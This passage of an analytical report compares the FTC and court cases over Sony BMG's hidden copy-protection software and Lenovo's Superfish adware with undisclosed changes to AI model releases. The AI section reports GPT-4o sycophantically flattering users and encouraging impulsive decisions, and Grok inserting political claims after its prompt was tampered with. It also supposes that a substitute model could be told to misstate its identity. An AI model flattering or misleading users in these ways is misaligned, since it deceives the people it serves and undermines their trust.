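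The secrecy also added little to the products' useful functions. The copy protection worked without the cloak. Some shoppers may have liked seeing similar products, but VisualDiscovery did not need to decrypt their banking connections to show them, since its second version showed ads without touching encrypted pages.

The FTC's letter *In the Matter of Sony BMG Music Entertainment* (2007) answered Jeffrey Harris, a member of the public who regarded all copy-protection software as malware and wanted the agency to ban it. The FTC replied that copy protection has legitimate uses, and that it had not alleged that merely installing such software was unfair. It had charged Sony BMG with installing vulnerable software without adequate notice or consent, and with hiding it so that people could not remove it.

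The FTC took the same approach to adware. Its charges against Lenovo concerned the interception, the data collection and the lack of security checks. The settlement allows Lenovo to preinstall advertising software if the customer expressly agrees. After the settlement, one commenter asked the agency to investigate all software bundled with new computers. The FTC replied only that it would consider the request carefully.

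This restraint follows from the tractor decision. The commissioners wrote that the FTC does not ordinarily try to dictate what companies do, and that it aims to let consumers make their own decisions. To do so, consumers need information that almost anyone would consider essential, such as whether a product is fit for use or has a serious hidden danger.

### Responsibility for a supplier's code

Sony BMG and Lenovo did not write the hidden software, but the FTC still held each company responsible for what it had put on its customers' computers. The FTC can establish deception without proving that the seller meant to mislead.

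Lenovo also asked for a number of changes to Superfish's existing product. Superfish licensed Komodia's interception tool because Lenovo demanded ads in every browser. Lenovo then approved the tool without further questions, even though Superfish had warned that antivirus companies might block the software.

Antivirus companies block software they consider dangerous or unwanted, so Lenovo could have asked which of these they were likely to consider the program, and why. It may have seen the warning as a commercial problem, since a blocked program shows no ads.

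According to the FTC, this was one of several failures. Lenovo had no written security standards for other companies' software on its laptops and did not adequately train the employees who tested it. It did not ask Superfish about its security practices or any tests Superfish had run, and its contract did not require Superfish to protect users' data with reasonable security measures. Lenovo also did not reasonably test VisualDiscovery before installing it. The FTC said that readily available and relatively cheap measures would have revealed the flaws. That is plausible, given that Robert Graham extracted the private key and its password in about three hours.

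Halderman and Felten describe a difference in incentives that helps explain how a large company can end up selling a supplier's dangerous software. A start-up supplier has less reputation to lose than a record label and more to gain from each computer that runs its software. Halderman and Felten therefore expect the supplier to cut corners on security and to push the software onto more machines than the label would.

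The supplier can act against the label's interests because the label doesn't know exactly what the supplier has built. If it did, it could insist on something safer. Halderman and Felten give the example of SunnComm's decision to install MediaMax even when the buyer declined the licence, which was hard to justify legally or ethically but put the software on more computers.

The Lenovo case only partly fits this account. Lenovo, the large company with the valuable brand, made the demand that led to the interception, and Superfish, the smaller supplier, volunteered a warning. But Lenovo was ignorant in the way Halderman and Felten describe, though it could have learned more by asking. It was also a step further from the code, because Superfish had licensed the dangerous component from Komodia.

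The review charge is about flaws that a company cannot disclose because it does not know about them. It would still have applied if Lenovo had described VisualDiscovery's interception accurately and obtained proper consent to it, because Lenovo could not have warned customers that every laptop carried the same private key unless someone had checked.

In the earlier Sony BMG case, the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the FTC's 2007 order to require the company to test all its software for security problems before release and send the agency the results. The FTC (2007) replied that such testing was good business practice, but that its complaint did not allege that failing to test was unfair.

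The FTC did not say that failing to test was lawful, and it may have charged only Lenovo with this failure because the evidence differed. Lenovo was warned before it approved the Komodia tool, whereas the known warning to Sony BMG came from F-Secure after the discs had been on sale for months. But most of the failures the FTC listed in 2017, such as the lack of written standards and of any contractual requirement, were unrelated to the warning. If Sony BMG had checked its suppliers' work as little as Lenovo did, the FTC could have made much the same charge ten years earlier.

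## The lawsuits, the settlements and what they required

The FTC could order Sony BMG and Lenovo to behave differently in future, but it couldn't fine them for what they had already done because, as Next TV explains, the agency cannot impose civil penalties for a first offence. Customers sued for compensation themselves, and state attorneys general used state laws to obtain money that the FTC could not.

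### Sony BMG and its customers

A federal court in New York combined the main class actions against Sony BMG, in which a few buyers sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, as *In re SONY BMG CD Technologies Litigation*. It approved a settlement in May 2006. Someone with an XCP disc could exchange it for an unprotected copy and also choose either $7.50 and one free album download or three free album downloads. Buyers of MediaMax 5.0 discs could download the same album and one other, while buyers of MediaMax 3.0 discs could download only the same album.

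The unprotected copy gave XCP buyers roughly what they thought they had bought, and the downloads cost Sony BMG much less than their retail price. But buyers had to hear about the offer and claim it, and few seem to have sent their discs back. The State Attorneys General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance or Discontinuance*, an agreement that Sony BMG signed on 20 December 2006, reports that about 5 million XCP discs were shipped and 3 million bought. About 3 million had still not been returned more than a year after the recall began. These are round numbers, but they suggest that the recall mostly retrieved unsold stock from shops.

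### Texas and the other states

Texas was the first state to sue, under its Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act, which had taken effect in September 2005, two months earlier. The act fit XCP better than general consumer law did because it dealt directly with hiding. Among other things, it prohibited giving files deceptive names to keep an owner from finding and removing them. The FTC, by contrast, had to link the hiding to an injury.

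The Texas law allowed penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation. Sony BMG settled with Texas in December 2006 for $750,000, less than the maximum penalty for eight violations. It settled with California for the same amount at the same time.

The agreement of 20 December covered 39 other states and the District of Columbia. Sony BMG paid their governments $4.25 million for legal costs, consumer education and similar purposes. Some press reports mistakenly called this the class settlement. If XCP had disabled their CD drives, buyers in those states could separately claim $25 without repair receipts, or up to $175 with them.

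Together, the payments to the states came to $5.75 million, or about 34 cents for each of the roughly 17 million discs that the FTC counted as sold. The other terms probably mattered more. Under the State Attorneys General's agreement, Sony BMG had to:

- stop making XCP and MediaMax discs, and destroy the MediaMax discs in its wholesale stock
- have an independent expert test any new DRM software before it manufactured discs with it
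- obtain an outside security assessment within 180 days and then every year for five years
- tell customers and major security companies about any serious flaw
- make its DRM software appear in the Windows list of installed programs, where the owner could remove it
- stop using licence terms that ended the buyer's rights after a bankruptcy or a missed update

Sony BMG had therefore promised most of the states the testing before release that the FTC later declined to require.

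In the states' agreement, the ban on hiding files also covers files that an ordinary user could see only through the command prompt. Otherwise, Sony BMG might have argued that XCP's folder was not hidden, because someone who knew its name could open it from a command prompt.

### The FTC's order against Sony BMG

The FTC's 2007 order bans copy-protection software that keeps a computer's owner from readily finding or removing it. The ban covers hiding files and folders, giving them random or misleading names, and misrepresenting the purpose of files or registry entries, all of which XCP did.

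Sony BMG also may not install copy-protection software without providing a reasonable and effective way to uninstall it. The order defines uninstalling as removing every file and registry key that the software added and restoring anything it altered. A tool that deleted `crater.sys` but left Windows set to load it, so that the CD drive disappeared, would not meet this definition.

The order's one exception allows an uninstaller to leave behind the record of how many copies the buyer has made, if Sony BMG discloses this before installation and the record does not affect the computer's operation. Without that record, a buyer could have reset the three-copy limit by removing and reinstalling the software.

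For discs made before the order became final, Sony BMG may not use for marketing any information its player collects, and must destroy that information within three days of receiving it. This restriction was largely a precaution. According to the State Attorneys General, an outside consultant had audited the player's banner function and confirmed that nobody was using it to collect personal information or monitor what people listened to.

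The FTC also required Sony BMG to extend the class settlement's exchange programme into 2007 and to pay up to $150 for repairs to computers that owners had damaged while trying to remove XCP. Owners had 180 days to claim. The states' limit was $175, but the FTC's offer applied in every state.

The order was in some respects milder than the agreement with the states. It allowed Sony BMG to release more MediaMax 5.0 discs if the package warned that the disc would create a security vulnerability and explained where to download a patch, though few shops would have wanted to stock a CD with that label. The order also covers only audio CDs, not the same software on a memory stick or in a music download.

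The order will end on 28 June 2027 at the earliest. If the government sues in federal court over a violation before then, the order will generally last 20 years from the date of that suit.

### The claims against Lenovo

Lenovo's customers sued in nine federal districts. In June 2015 a judicial panel sent the suits to one court in California, which combined 27 of them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Interim Lead Counsel* (2015).

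Judge Ronald Whyte's 2016 *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss and Motion for Class Certification* summarised the buyers' allegations. They said that in June 2014 Lenovo and Superfish had agreed to share profits, although some Lenovo executives had expressed concern about VisualDiscovery. They also said that in mid-September an IT manager at a major bank had complained to Lenovo that the program was using a fake root certificate to intercept secure communications, in effect a man-in-the-middle attack.

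In its account of the September warning, the FTC mentions only "problems" with encrypted sites. If the buyers' complaint is right, however, someone told Lenovo about the interception itself five months before the public learned of it. The buyers did not claim that the bank manager mentioned the shared private key, so Lenovo may still have been unaware of the worst flaw.

The buyers brought twelve claims against Lenovo under federal, California and New York law. In October 2016 Whyte dismissed five of them, along with a request for an injunction, but allowed the buyers to rewrite and refile them.

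| Claim | Law | What it concerns | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Federal | Access to computers without authorisation | Let stand |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act | Federal | Devices for intercepting communications | Dismissed |
| Unfair Competition Law | California | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Let stand |
| Consumers Legal Remedies Act | California | Deception in sales to consumers | Let stand |
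| Computer Crime Law | California | Use of computers or data without permission | Let stand |
| Consumer Protection Against Computer Spyware Act | California | Spyware | Dismissed |
| Invasion of Privacy Act | California | Wiretapping and eavesdropping | Let stand |
| Negligence | California | Carelessness that causes harm | Dismissed |
| Trespass to chattels | California | Interference with someone's belongings | Let stand |
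| Deceptive practices statute | New York | Deceptive business practices | Dismissed |
| Negligence | New York | Carelessness that causes harm | Dismissed |
| Trespass to chattels | New York | Interference with someone's belongings | Let stand |

At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The seven surviving claims were therefore unproven, but the ruling is the closest any court came to judging VisualDiscovery.

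Lenovo argued that the buyers could not sue in federal court because they had suffered no harm. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury or face an imminent one. Whyte agreed with Lenovo about the security flaws, because they would hurt buyers only if an attacker exploited them, and the threat of a future attack was too speculative. But he let the buyers sue over the slower performance and loss of privacy that they said had already happened, and over paying more for the laptops than they would have if they had known about the software.

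The FTC can call a practice unfair if it is *likely* to cause substantial injury, and its charge that Lenovo had failed to review the software was mostly about risk. The buyers could not sue on that basis. They would have had a much weaker case if VisualDiscovery had been fast and had respected their privacy but had still put the same private key on every laptop.

Lenovo had made a similar argument before the ruling, writing in an August 2016 brief that the case was about "a theoretical software security vulnerability that never materialized" (quoted in Mealey's, 2016).

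Lenovo also disputed the computer-fraud claim, arguing that it was authorised to access the laptops when it installed the software. Whyte rejected this argument because the buyers accused Lenovo of conspiring with Superfish to give Superfish access to the laptops after customers had bought them.

### A duty to disclose under California law

The two California consumer claims concerned Lenovo's silence before the sale. Girard Gibbs, a law firm representing the buyers, quotes Lenovo's defence in *California’s “Safety Requirement” Takes Another Hit*. Lenovo relied on an earlier decision that a manufacturer has no duty to consumers beyond its warranty unless it has misrepresented something or the product is unsafe.

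Judge Whyte let the claims go ahead. They rested on Lenovo's failure to disclose material information that only Lenovo had, according to Girard Gibbs' *California Consumer Protection Laws May Impose A Duty to Disclose Even Absent a Safety Issue*.

In California, a seller may have to disclose a fact because buyers would care about it and have no other way to learn it. Under the FTC's tractor decision, a pure omission is not deceptive, even if buyers would have cared about the missing information. The hidden program that counts how often a laptop's lid opens is probably neither deceptive nor unfair under the FTC's standards, but California's rule might require the seller to disclose it. A buyer would still have to persuade a court that the counter mattered and that they would have paid less for a laptop with one.

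### The Lenovo class settlement

Superfish settled with the buyers first, paying $1 million and agreeing to supply documents and make employees available for interviews, which helped the buyers' lawyers in their case against Lenovo. The lawyers reviewed more than 100,000 pages and questioned eight Lenovo employees under oath. In April 2018, Lenovo agreed to pay $7.3 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved both settlements a year later in its *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2019).

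The combined $8.3 million covered about 797,000 purchasers, or about $10.40 a laptop. The lawyers received $2.49 million in fees and about $341,000 for expenses, and the four named plaintiffs received $5,000 each. That left about $5.45 million, or $6.80 a laptop, before the cost of running the settlement.

The administrator received 130,058 claim forms, about one for every six purchasers, so claimants could expect more than the average per purchaser. The parties estimated that someone who filed a simple claim would receive at least $45, and that someone who documented a loss could recover up to $750. Dividing the remaining money by all the forms gives only about $42 each, so the estimate must have assumed that some forms would be invalid.

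The low number of claims does not necessarily mean that buyers were content. Notices reached about 440,000 email addresses and 193,000 postal addresses, but they arrived four years after the affair, when many people had probably replaced the laptop or forgotten about it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took the single objection and 77 withdrawals as "overwhelming support", but people had little to gain by objecting, so their silence is weak evidence of support.

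Lenovo's settlement also covered only laptops bought between September 2014 and February 2015. It excluded anyone who bought a leftover laptop with the original program in spring 2015, after Lenovo knew about the flaws.

### Lenovo's settlements with the governments

SecurityWeek reported that Lenovo paid the 32 states $3.5 million, with California receiving the largest share at $389,204. With the class settlement, Lenovo's payments totaled $10.8 million, or about $13.50 per affected laptop.

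Lenovo paid nothing under the FTC's part of the settlement. Under the order attached to the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2017), Lenovo may not misrepresent what certain preinstalled programs do, and must obtain the owner's "affirmative express consent" before such a program first runs. Lenovo must describe the program's advertising and data sharing separately from any licence or privacy policy, which the FTC had not required of Sony BMG. It must also let owners withdraw their consent and disable or remove the program.

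The consent rule covers preinstalled programs that insert advertisements into web browsing or send certain personal information to someone else. VisualDiscovery would be covered because of its advertisements. Interception alone doesn't trigger the rule, even though it was at the centre of the case. A program that decrypted the owner's traffic but kept it on the laptop and showed no advertisements would not need consent under the order, though the FTC could bring a new unfairness charge.

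Lenovo must also run a broader security programme for 20 years. It must assess the risks in most of the consumer software it preinstalls, test its safeguards, choose suppliers that can maintain adequate security, and require them by contract to do so. These duties closely match the failures the FTC alleged. According to JD Supra, such a specific programme was new in the agency's data-security settlements, which had previously required programmes covering everything a company did with consumers' information.

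An independent professional must assess the programme after the first 180 days and every two years after that. Lenovo must send the FTC the first assessment, but later ones only if the agency asks. The FTC can therefore check whether the programme is working without reviewing every report, though it may not learn about a problem unless it has a reason to ask.

Neither the consent rule nor the security programme covers products such as device drivers, operating systems, and system software designed to "configure, optimize or maintain a computer". The order also excludes phones, tablets sold without keyboards, and computers sold specifically to companies with more than 1,000 employees. Browsers, antivirus programs and parental-control software are exempt from the consent rule but not from the security programme. Keeping them in the security programme is sensible, since makers of parental-control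 and antivirus software had also used Komodia's faulty tool.

### What the settlements left out

Neither company admitted breaking the law. Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the allegations in its agreement, then said publicly that it disagreed with them. No court found either company liable, so the cases left no judgment that other companies could use to determine which hidden software functions are illegal.

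Neither company paid the FTC a fine, but each violation of its order could cost Lenovo up to $40,654 at the rate in force when the FTC announced the settlement. The first company to try a new kind of hidden software therefore faces less risk from the agency than a company already under an order.

The FTC's order against Lenovo also did nothing for people who had already bought the laptops. When a member of the public wrote to ask for a payment, the FTC (2017) replied that its settlement was not a consumer class action. It then made the order final without changes.

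Preloaded ad software and copy-protected CDs both remained legal. Lenovo "does not have to stop pre-loading the software" if it gets consent and deals with the security problems, according to Next TV's *FTC Settles with Lenovo Over Ad Software*. The state attorneys general took no position on whether Sony BMG should limit how many copies a buyer could make.

The FTC's orders also name only the companies that sold the products. First 4 Internet, SunnComm, Superfish and Komodia wrote the code, and the orders would not have stopped them from selling it to someone else.

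### Whether anyone was deterred

Sony BMG announced on 11 November 2005 that it would stop making XCP discs, before any government had sued it. The announcement came ten days before the Texas suit and more than a year before the FTC announced its settlement. The company stopped making MediaMax discs the same month. Bad publicity and the prospect of lawsuits seem to have been the main reasons it stopped, though the later orders made it harder to resume.

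The Sony BMG case did not deter Lenovo, which began selling laptops with VisualDiscovery in August 2014, seven years after the FTC's order against Sony BMG became final. The order's terms cover only copy protection on discs, so Lenovo could have read it as a rule about rootkits and music CDs. A company would have had to infer the general lesson about consent.

Two incidents later in 2015 are sometimes taken as proof that the Superfish affair changed nothing. In the first, some Lenovo computers contained a program called Lenovo Service Engine in their firmware, the built-in code that starts a computer before Windows loads. The firmware used a Windows feature meant for computer makers to install Lenovo's software each time Windows started. The software therefore came back even if an owner erased the disk and reinstalled Windows to get rid of it. On laptops it included OneKey Optimizer, and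 on desktops the service sent Lenovo some basic information about the machine. After a researcher found security flaws in the service, Lenovo released firmware updates at the end of July to remove it.

Lenovo had begun shipping computers with the service in late 2014, before the public knew about Superfish, so the decision to install it is weak evidence about deterrence. It is better evidence of how thoroughly Lenovo reviewed its other software after February 2015. The 2017 order might not have helped either, because a program that optimises a computer looks like the "system software" the order excludes. Lenovo could argue that neither the consent rule nor the security programme applied to it.

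Dell's case is harder to excuse, because the Superfish flaw was already well known in the industry when Dell began installing a root certificate called eDellRoot on its computers in August 2015. The matching private key was installed beside it and was the same on every machine. Anyone who extracted the key could impersonate websites to other Dell owners, as Robert Graham had done with Superfish's key that February. Users discovered the certificate in November, but if they deleted it, a Dell program reinstalled it.

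Dell apologised and quickly published removal instructions. It said the certificate was meant to help its support staff identify a customer's computer, and there is no sign that Dell used it to intercept traffic or show advertisements. Dell had apparently learned from Superfish that adware was dangerous but did not check its own support software for the same fault.

Both incidents happened before Lenovo settled with the FTC and the states in 2017, so they can't show whether the settlements worked, only what effect the publicity and the first lawsuits had. Lenovo says that it responded to Superfish by limiting the software it preinstalls and introducing security and privacy reviews, and that these changes were "largely consistent" with what it later agreed to do. Lenovo's account is plausible, since the company had good reason to avoid another scandal.

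Fines and lawsuits can discourage a company from taking a risk it knows about. They would have done less to stop Dell, which seems not to have realised it was taking one. Required testing and outside assessments are better suited to catching that kind of mistake.

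## What counts as an undisclosed change to an AI model release

Mark Russinovich and Robert Graham could analyze the Sony BMG and Lenovo software because it ran on customers' computers. Most people use AI models over the internet, and the models run on the developer's machines. The developer can change how a model behaves without installing anything on the user's computer, and the name on the user's screen stays the same.

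A user who notices that a model behaves differently can't easily tell whether the developer deliberately retrained it, the software has a fault, or a rogue employee edited it. Only some of these events resemble what Sony BMG and Lenovo did.

### The parts of a model release

A model release is an AI model as its developer offers it under a name. Its core is the weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets through training and that determine how the model responds to text. The developer adds standing instructions, filters, a system that runs the model, and documentation.

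New training changes the weights themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has already had its basic training and trains it further on ideal answers written by people or other models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, all under the same name. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number.

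A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming tool, that limited what the model could write between steps and told it to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that one evaluation later showed a 3% drop for two models, although their weights had not changed.

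A filter can make an even larger difference. In June 2026 Anthropic released the same weights under two names, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, programs that detect requests on certain topics, such as cybersecurity. When a classifier detects such a request in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing software exploits, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic disclosed this difference and gave the two versions different names, but a developer could add such a filter overnight to a model people already use and keep the name.

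Fable 5's fallback is an example of routing, in which a system decides which of several models answers a request. A user who chose one model by name may get an answer from another. Developers can also change how long a model reasons before it answers, which affects the quality of the result.

Compressed weights are harder to notice. A developer can save memory by storing each weight less precisely, for example as 0.81 instead of 0.8137. Most answers would stay much the same. But a model writes one word at a time, and when two words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one it picks. In a long calculation, one different choice can lead to a wrong result. Willison notes that complaints about a model getting worse often turn out to be unfounded, so a user's suspicion is not good evidence that a developer has compressed the weights.

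### Two questions about a change

An undisclosed modification is a change to a model release that affects the model's behaviour and that the developer made or approved without telling users.

Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 2. The answers to the two questions give four possibilities:

| | Users know | Users do not know |
|---|---|---|
| **The official source made or approved the change** | Announced fine-tune: the company retrains Heron 2 to give shorter answers and says so | Silent official change: the company retrains Heron 2 to recommend its own cloud service and says nothing |
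| **The official source did not make or approve it** | Labelled derivative: a law firm retrains Heron 2 and offers it as "LexHeron, adapted from Heron 2" | Tampered copy: a stranger alters the weights and uploads them as the original Heron 2 |

Only the silent official change is an undisclosed modification. A user could detect the tampered copy by comparing it with the weights the company published, but that check would not reveal a silent official change, because the altered weights are the ones the company published. Russinovich had the same problem when he bought an authentic CD from a reputable shop and it installed software that Sony BMG had not disclosed.

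The labelled derivative shows that a model's official source depends on the name it is released under. The law firm is the official source of LexHeron, and the company behind Heron 2 is not. If the firm later changes LexHeron without telling its clients, that is an undisclosed modification, even though the company behind Heron 2 had nothing to do with it.

It may also be unclear what counts as a change if a developer builds a hidden function into a model before its first release, because users would have no earlier version to compare it with. In that case, the sensible baseline is what the model's name and documentation would lead users to expect. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the definition by adding the function before the first release, much as Lenovo installed VisualDiscovery before it sold the laptops.

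Disclosure is often a matter of degree. Users who read a release note that mentions only "improvements" learn that something has changed but not what. A reasonable standard is that ordinary users could learn roughly how the model's behaviour has changed in a place they are likely to look. As with installed software, they don't need the technical details.

### Silence, denial and ignorance

A developer can stay silent about a change, or it can go further and deny or disguise it by telling users that nothing has changed or making the altered model look like the unaltered one. For example, it could instruct a substitute model to claim to be the model the user selected, much as First 4 Internet gave XCP's components misleading names.

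A user who suspects a change may learn the truth by asking a developer that has only kept silent about it, but a denial leaves the user more confident in a false belief.

Developers also approve changes without knowing all their effects. In August 2025 Anthropic updated the software that runs its models, and for 56.5 hours Claude Opus 4.1 gave worse answers to some requests. Anthropic later attributed several weeks of complaints to three infrastructure bugs, one of which was a routing error (InfoQ, 2025), and said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

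Anthropic could not have disclosed an effect it had not found. Its failure was in testing, as Lenovo's was with the shared private key. A change fully counts as an undisclosed modification once the developer learns of the effect and does not disclose it. If the developer trained the behaviour in on purpose and did not disclose it, the change counts from the start.

### Changes to ChatGPT in 2025

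OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One likely cause was a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer agreement, and OpenAI believes that the new score, together with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

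OpenAI made and approved the update, which answers the first question. The second is harder because accounts differ on whether OpenAI announced it. OpenAI later wrote that it "didn't proactively announce" the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes did not contain enough information. But Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that the company had announced the update and claimed that it would improve the model's intelligence and personality. The two accounts are consistent if the announcement was brief, since users could have learned that there was an update without learning that the model would now flatter them.

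OpenAI doesn't seem to have known that either. Its pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Their warning was vaguer than the one Superfish gave Lenovo about antivirus software.

The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already acknowledged the problem publicly that weekend. The update is therefore best described as an official change that OpenAI explained poorly and whose effect it discovered late, not as a concealed attempt to make people like the product more.

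OpenAI promised to communicate about even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, describes the change. OpenAI says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The update is close to the announced fine-tune in the grid, although the addendum came more than three weeks later.

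Between the promise and that update, ChatGPT users noticed another change. OpenAI had begun testing a system that sent some messages to a model other than the one the user had selected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying customers were angry about losing their preferred model when a conversation became emotionally or legally sensitive.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system could switch to a reasoning model or GPT-5 when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that any switching happened message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

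According to The Decoder, OpenAI had described this kind of routing in a blog post earlier that month, but as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress". Turley's description, which he gave after users had reacted, covered far more conversations. For those extra conversations, the routing was a silent official change until he explained it. It was not a denied change as long as ChatGPT answered accurately when asked about it.

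The routing also shows why a definition should cover the whole release and not only the weights. OpenAI could switch models mid-conversation without updating any of them, so a promise to announce model updates would not clearly apply to the switch.

### The altered instructions for Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast's account asked about a player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

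xAI said that the change had got around its review process for prompts. It promised measures to stop employees from modifying the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), which suggests that an employee was responsible. If so, this was tampering from inside the company. It belongs with the tampered copy in the grid, because xAI did not approve it, but users received it through xAI's own service and had no original to compare it with.

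This classification depends on xAI's claim that the change was unauthorised. A company has an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee for an embarrassing change, and outsiders can't see who approved it. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. A second unauthorised change within three months suggests that xAI had weak control over the prompt, though it doesn't show that the explanation was false.

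xAI then published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This lets outsiders read the instructions, if the published text is the one in use, but not predict their effects. In July 2025 Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed a directive from its instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts, in an interview that appears in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

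### Names that did not match the model

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. In the launch announcement that Willison quotes, Meta attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

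Meta had disclosed that a variant existed, and submitted it to LMArena as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules did not forbid customised models. But readers of the ranking were not told that the result did not apply to the public model. In a statement quoted by Birchtree, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It later tested the public version, which placed below several older models.

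Meta had tested a modified version of Maverick, but the weights people downloaded were not secretly altered. The release had misleading documentation rather than an undisclosed change to the model. A customer could still be worse off in much the same way, by choosing Maverick for a quality that only the tested version had.

On 19 March 2026, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. A developer soon found evidence that Cursor had built it on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* (2026). Anyone can download Kimi's weights and train them further.

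Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said in a statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, that Cursor was using Kimi under "an authorized commercial partnership". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the model was built on Kimi. He said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model had gone into the base, and the rest into Cursor's own training. *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, a less reliable account, adds that co-founder Aman Sanger admitted the company should have named Kimi from the start.

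Cursor did not name the supplier when it released Composer 2, which used Moonshot's Kimi model. Moonshot had authorised this use, so Composer 2 was not a tampered copy of Kimi. It was also a new model under a new name, not a silent change to a model that customers already used. The case would involve a hidden function only if Kimi had introduced behaviour that customers did not expect, and no such behaviour is known. Knowing the supplier would still help customers decide what to check for, much as knowing that Superfish used Komodia's tool would have helped a security researcher find the flaw.

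### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, and the definition applies differently to each.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes took so long to reason that the program seemed frozen. A message inside the program explained the change, and users could switch back, so the change was announced, at least in Claude Code. But Fortune (2026) reported in April that Pro subscribers to two related products, Cowork and the desktop version of Claude, could not change the default. Even if Anthropic had told those users about the change, they would have had no way to refuse it. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

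On 26 March Anthropic tried to save time by clearing the model's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program cleared it again at every later step of the session, so the model no longer had its reasoning for earlier choices and began repeating itself. Anthropic did not know about this effect and took more than a week to find and confirm the cause once it began investigating.

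The third change, made on 16 April, was an instruction to write shorter answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem, but withdrew it four days later after broader tests. In its account, Anthropic mentions notifying users about the reasoning effort but not about the new instruction, which therefore appears to have been an official change made without notice to users and with an unexpected drawback.

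Users couldn't separate these causes because each change affected different people at different times. Anthropic also had trouble at first distinguishing the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. It wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", and nothing in its account of the three changes contradicts this. Less than two months later, it released a model that it intended to perform worse on certain requests.

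### A filter kept vague for security

A developer can disclose a safety filter without publishing exactly what triggers it. If the developer tells users that the filter exists, what subjects it covers and what happens when it acts, they know how the model's behaviour differs, so the filter is not an undisclosed modification. The developer has a good reason to withhold the triggers, because someone who wants help with a weapon could use them to word a request that the filter misses.

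Anthropic went further when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Besides the visible filters for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, it added hidden limits on requests for help developing the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic wrote that the limits would "not be visible to the user" and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

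Anthropic had written that Fable 5 would keep answering in these cases, but less effectively, and would not fall back to another model. The methods for making it less effective included rewriting the prompt, adding a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), and training a small number of extra or selected weights. Some press reports instead described this as a silent switch to a weaker model.

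Anthropic disclosed all this in a 319-page system card, a document about a model's abilities and safety, and readers found it within a day. Like Sears's tracking, the policy was public to anyone who read far enough. But users still had no way to know when an answer had been deliberately weakened. An engineer who received a poor design for an AI chip, for example, could not tell whether the model was incapable of a better one or had been limited by the policy. According to Fortune (2026), critics think a tool should either do what someone asks or say that it won't.

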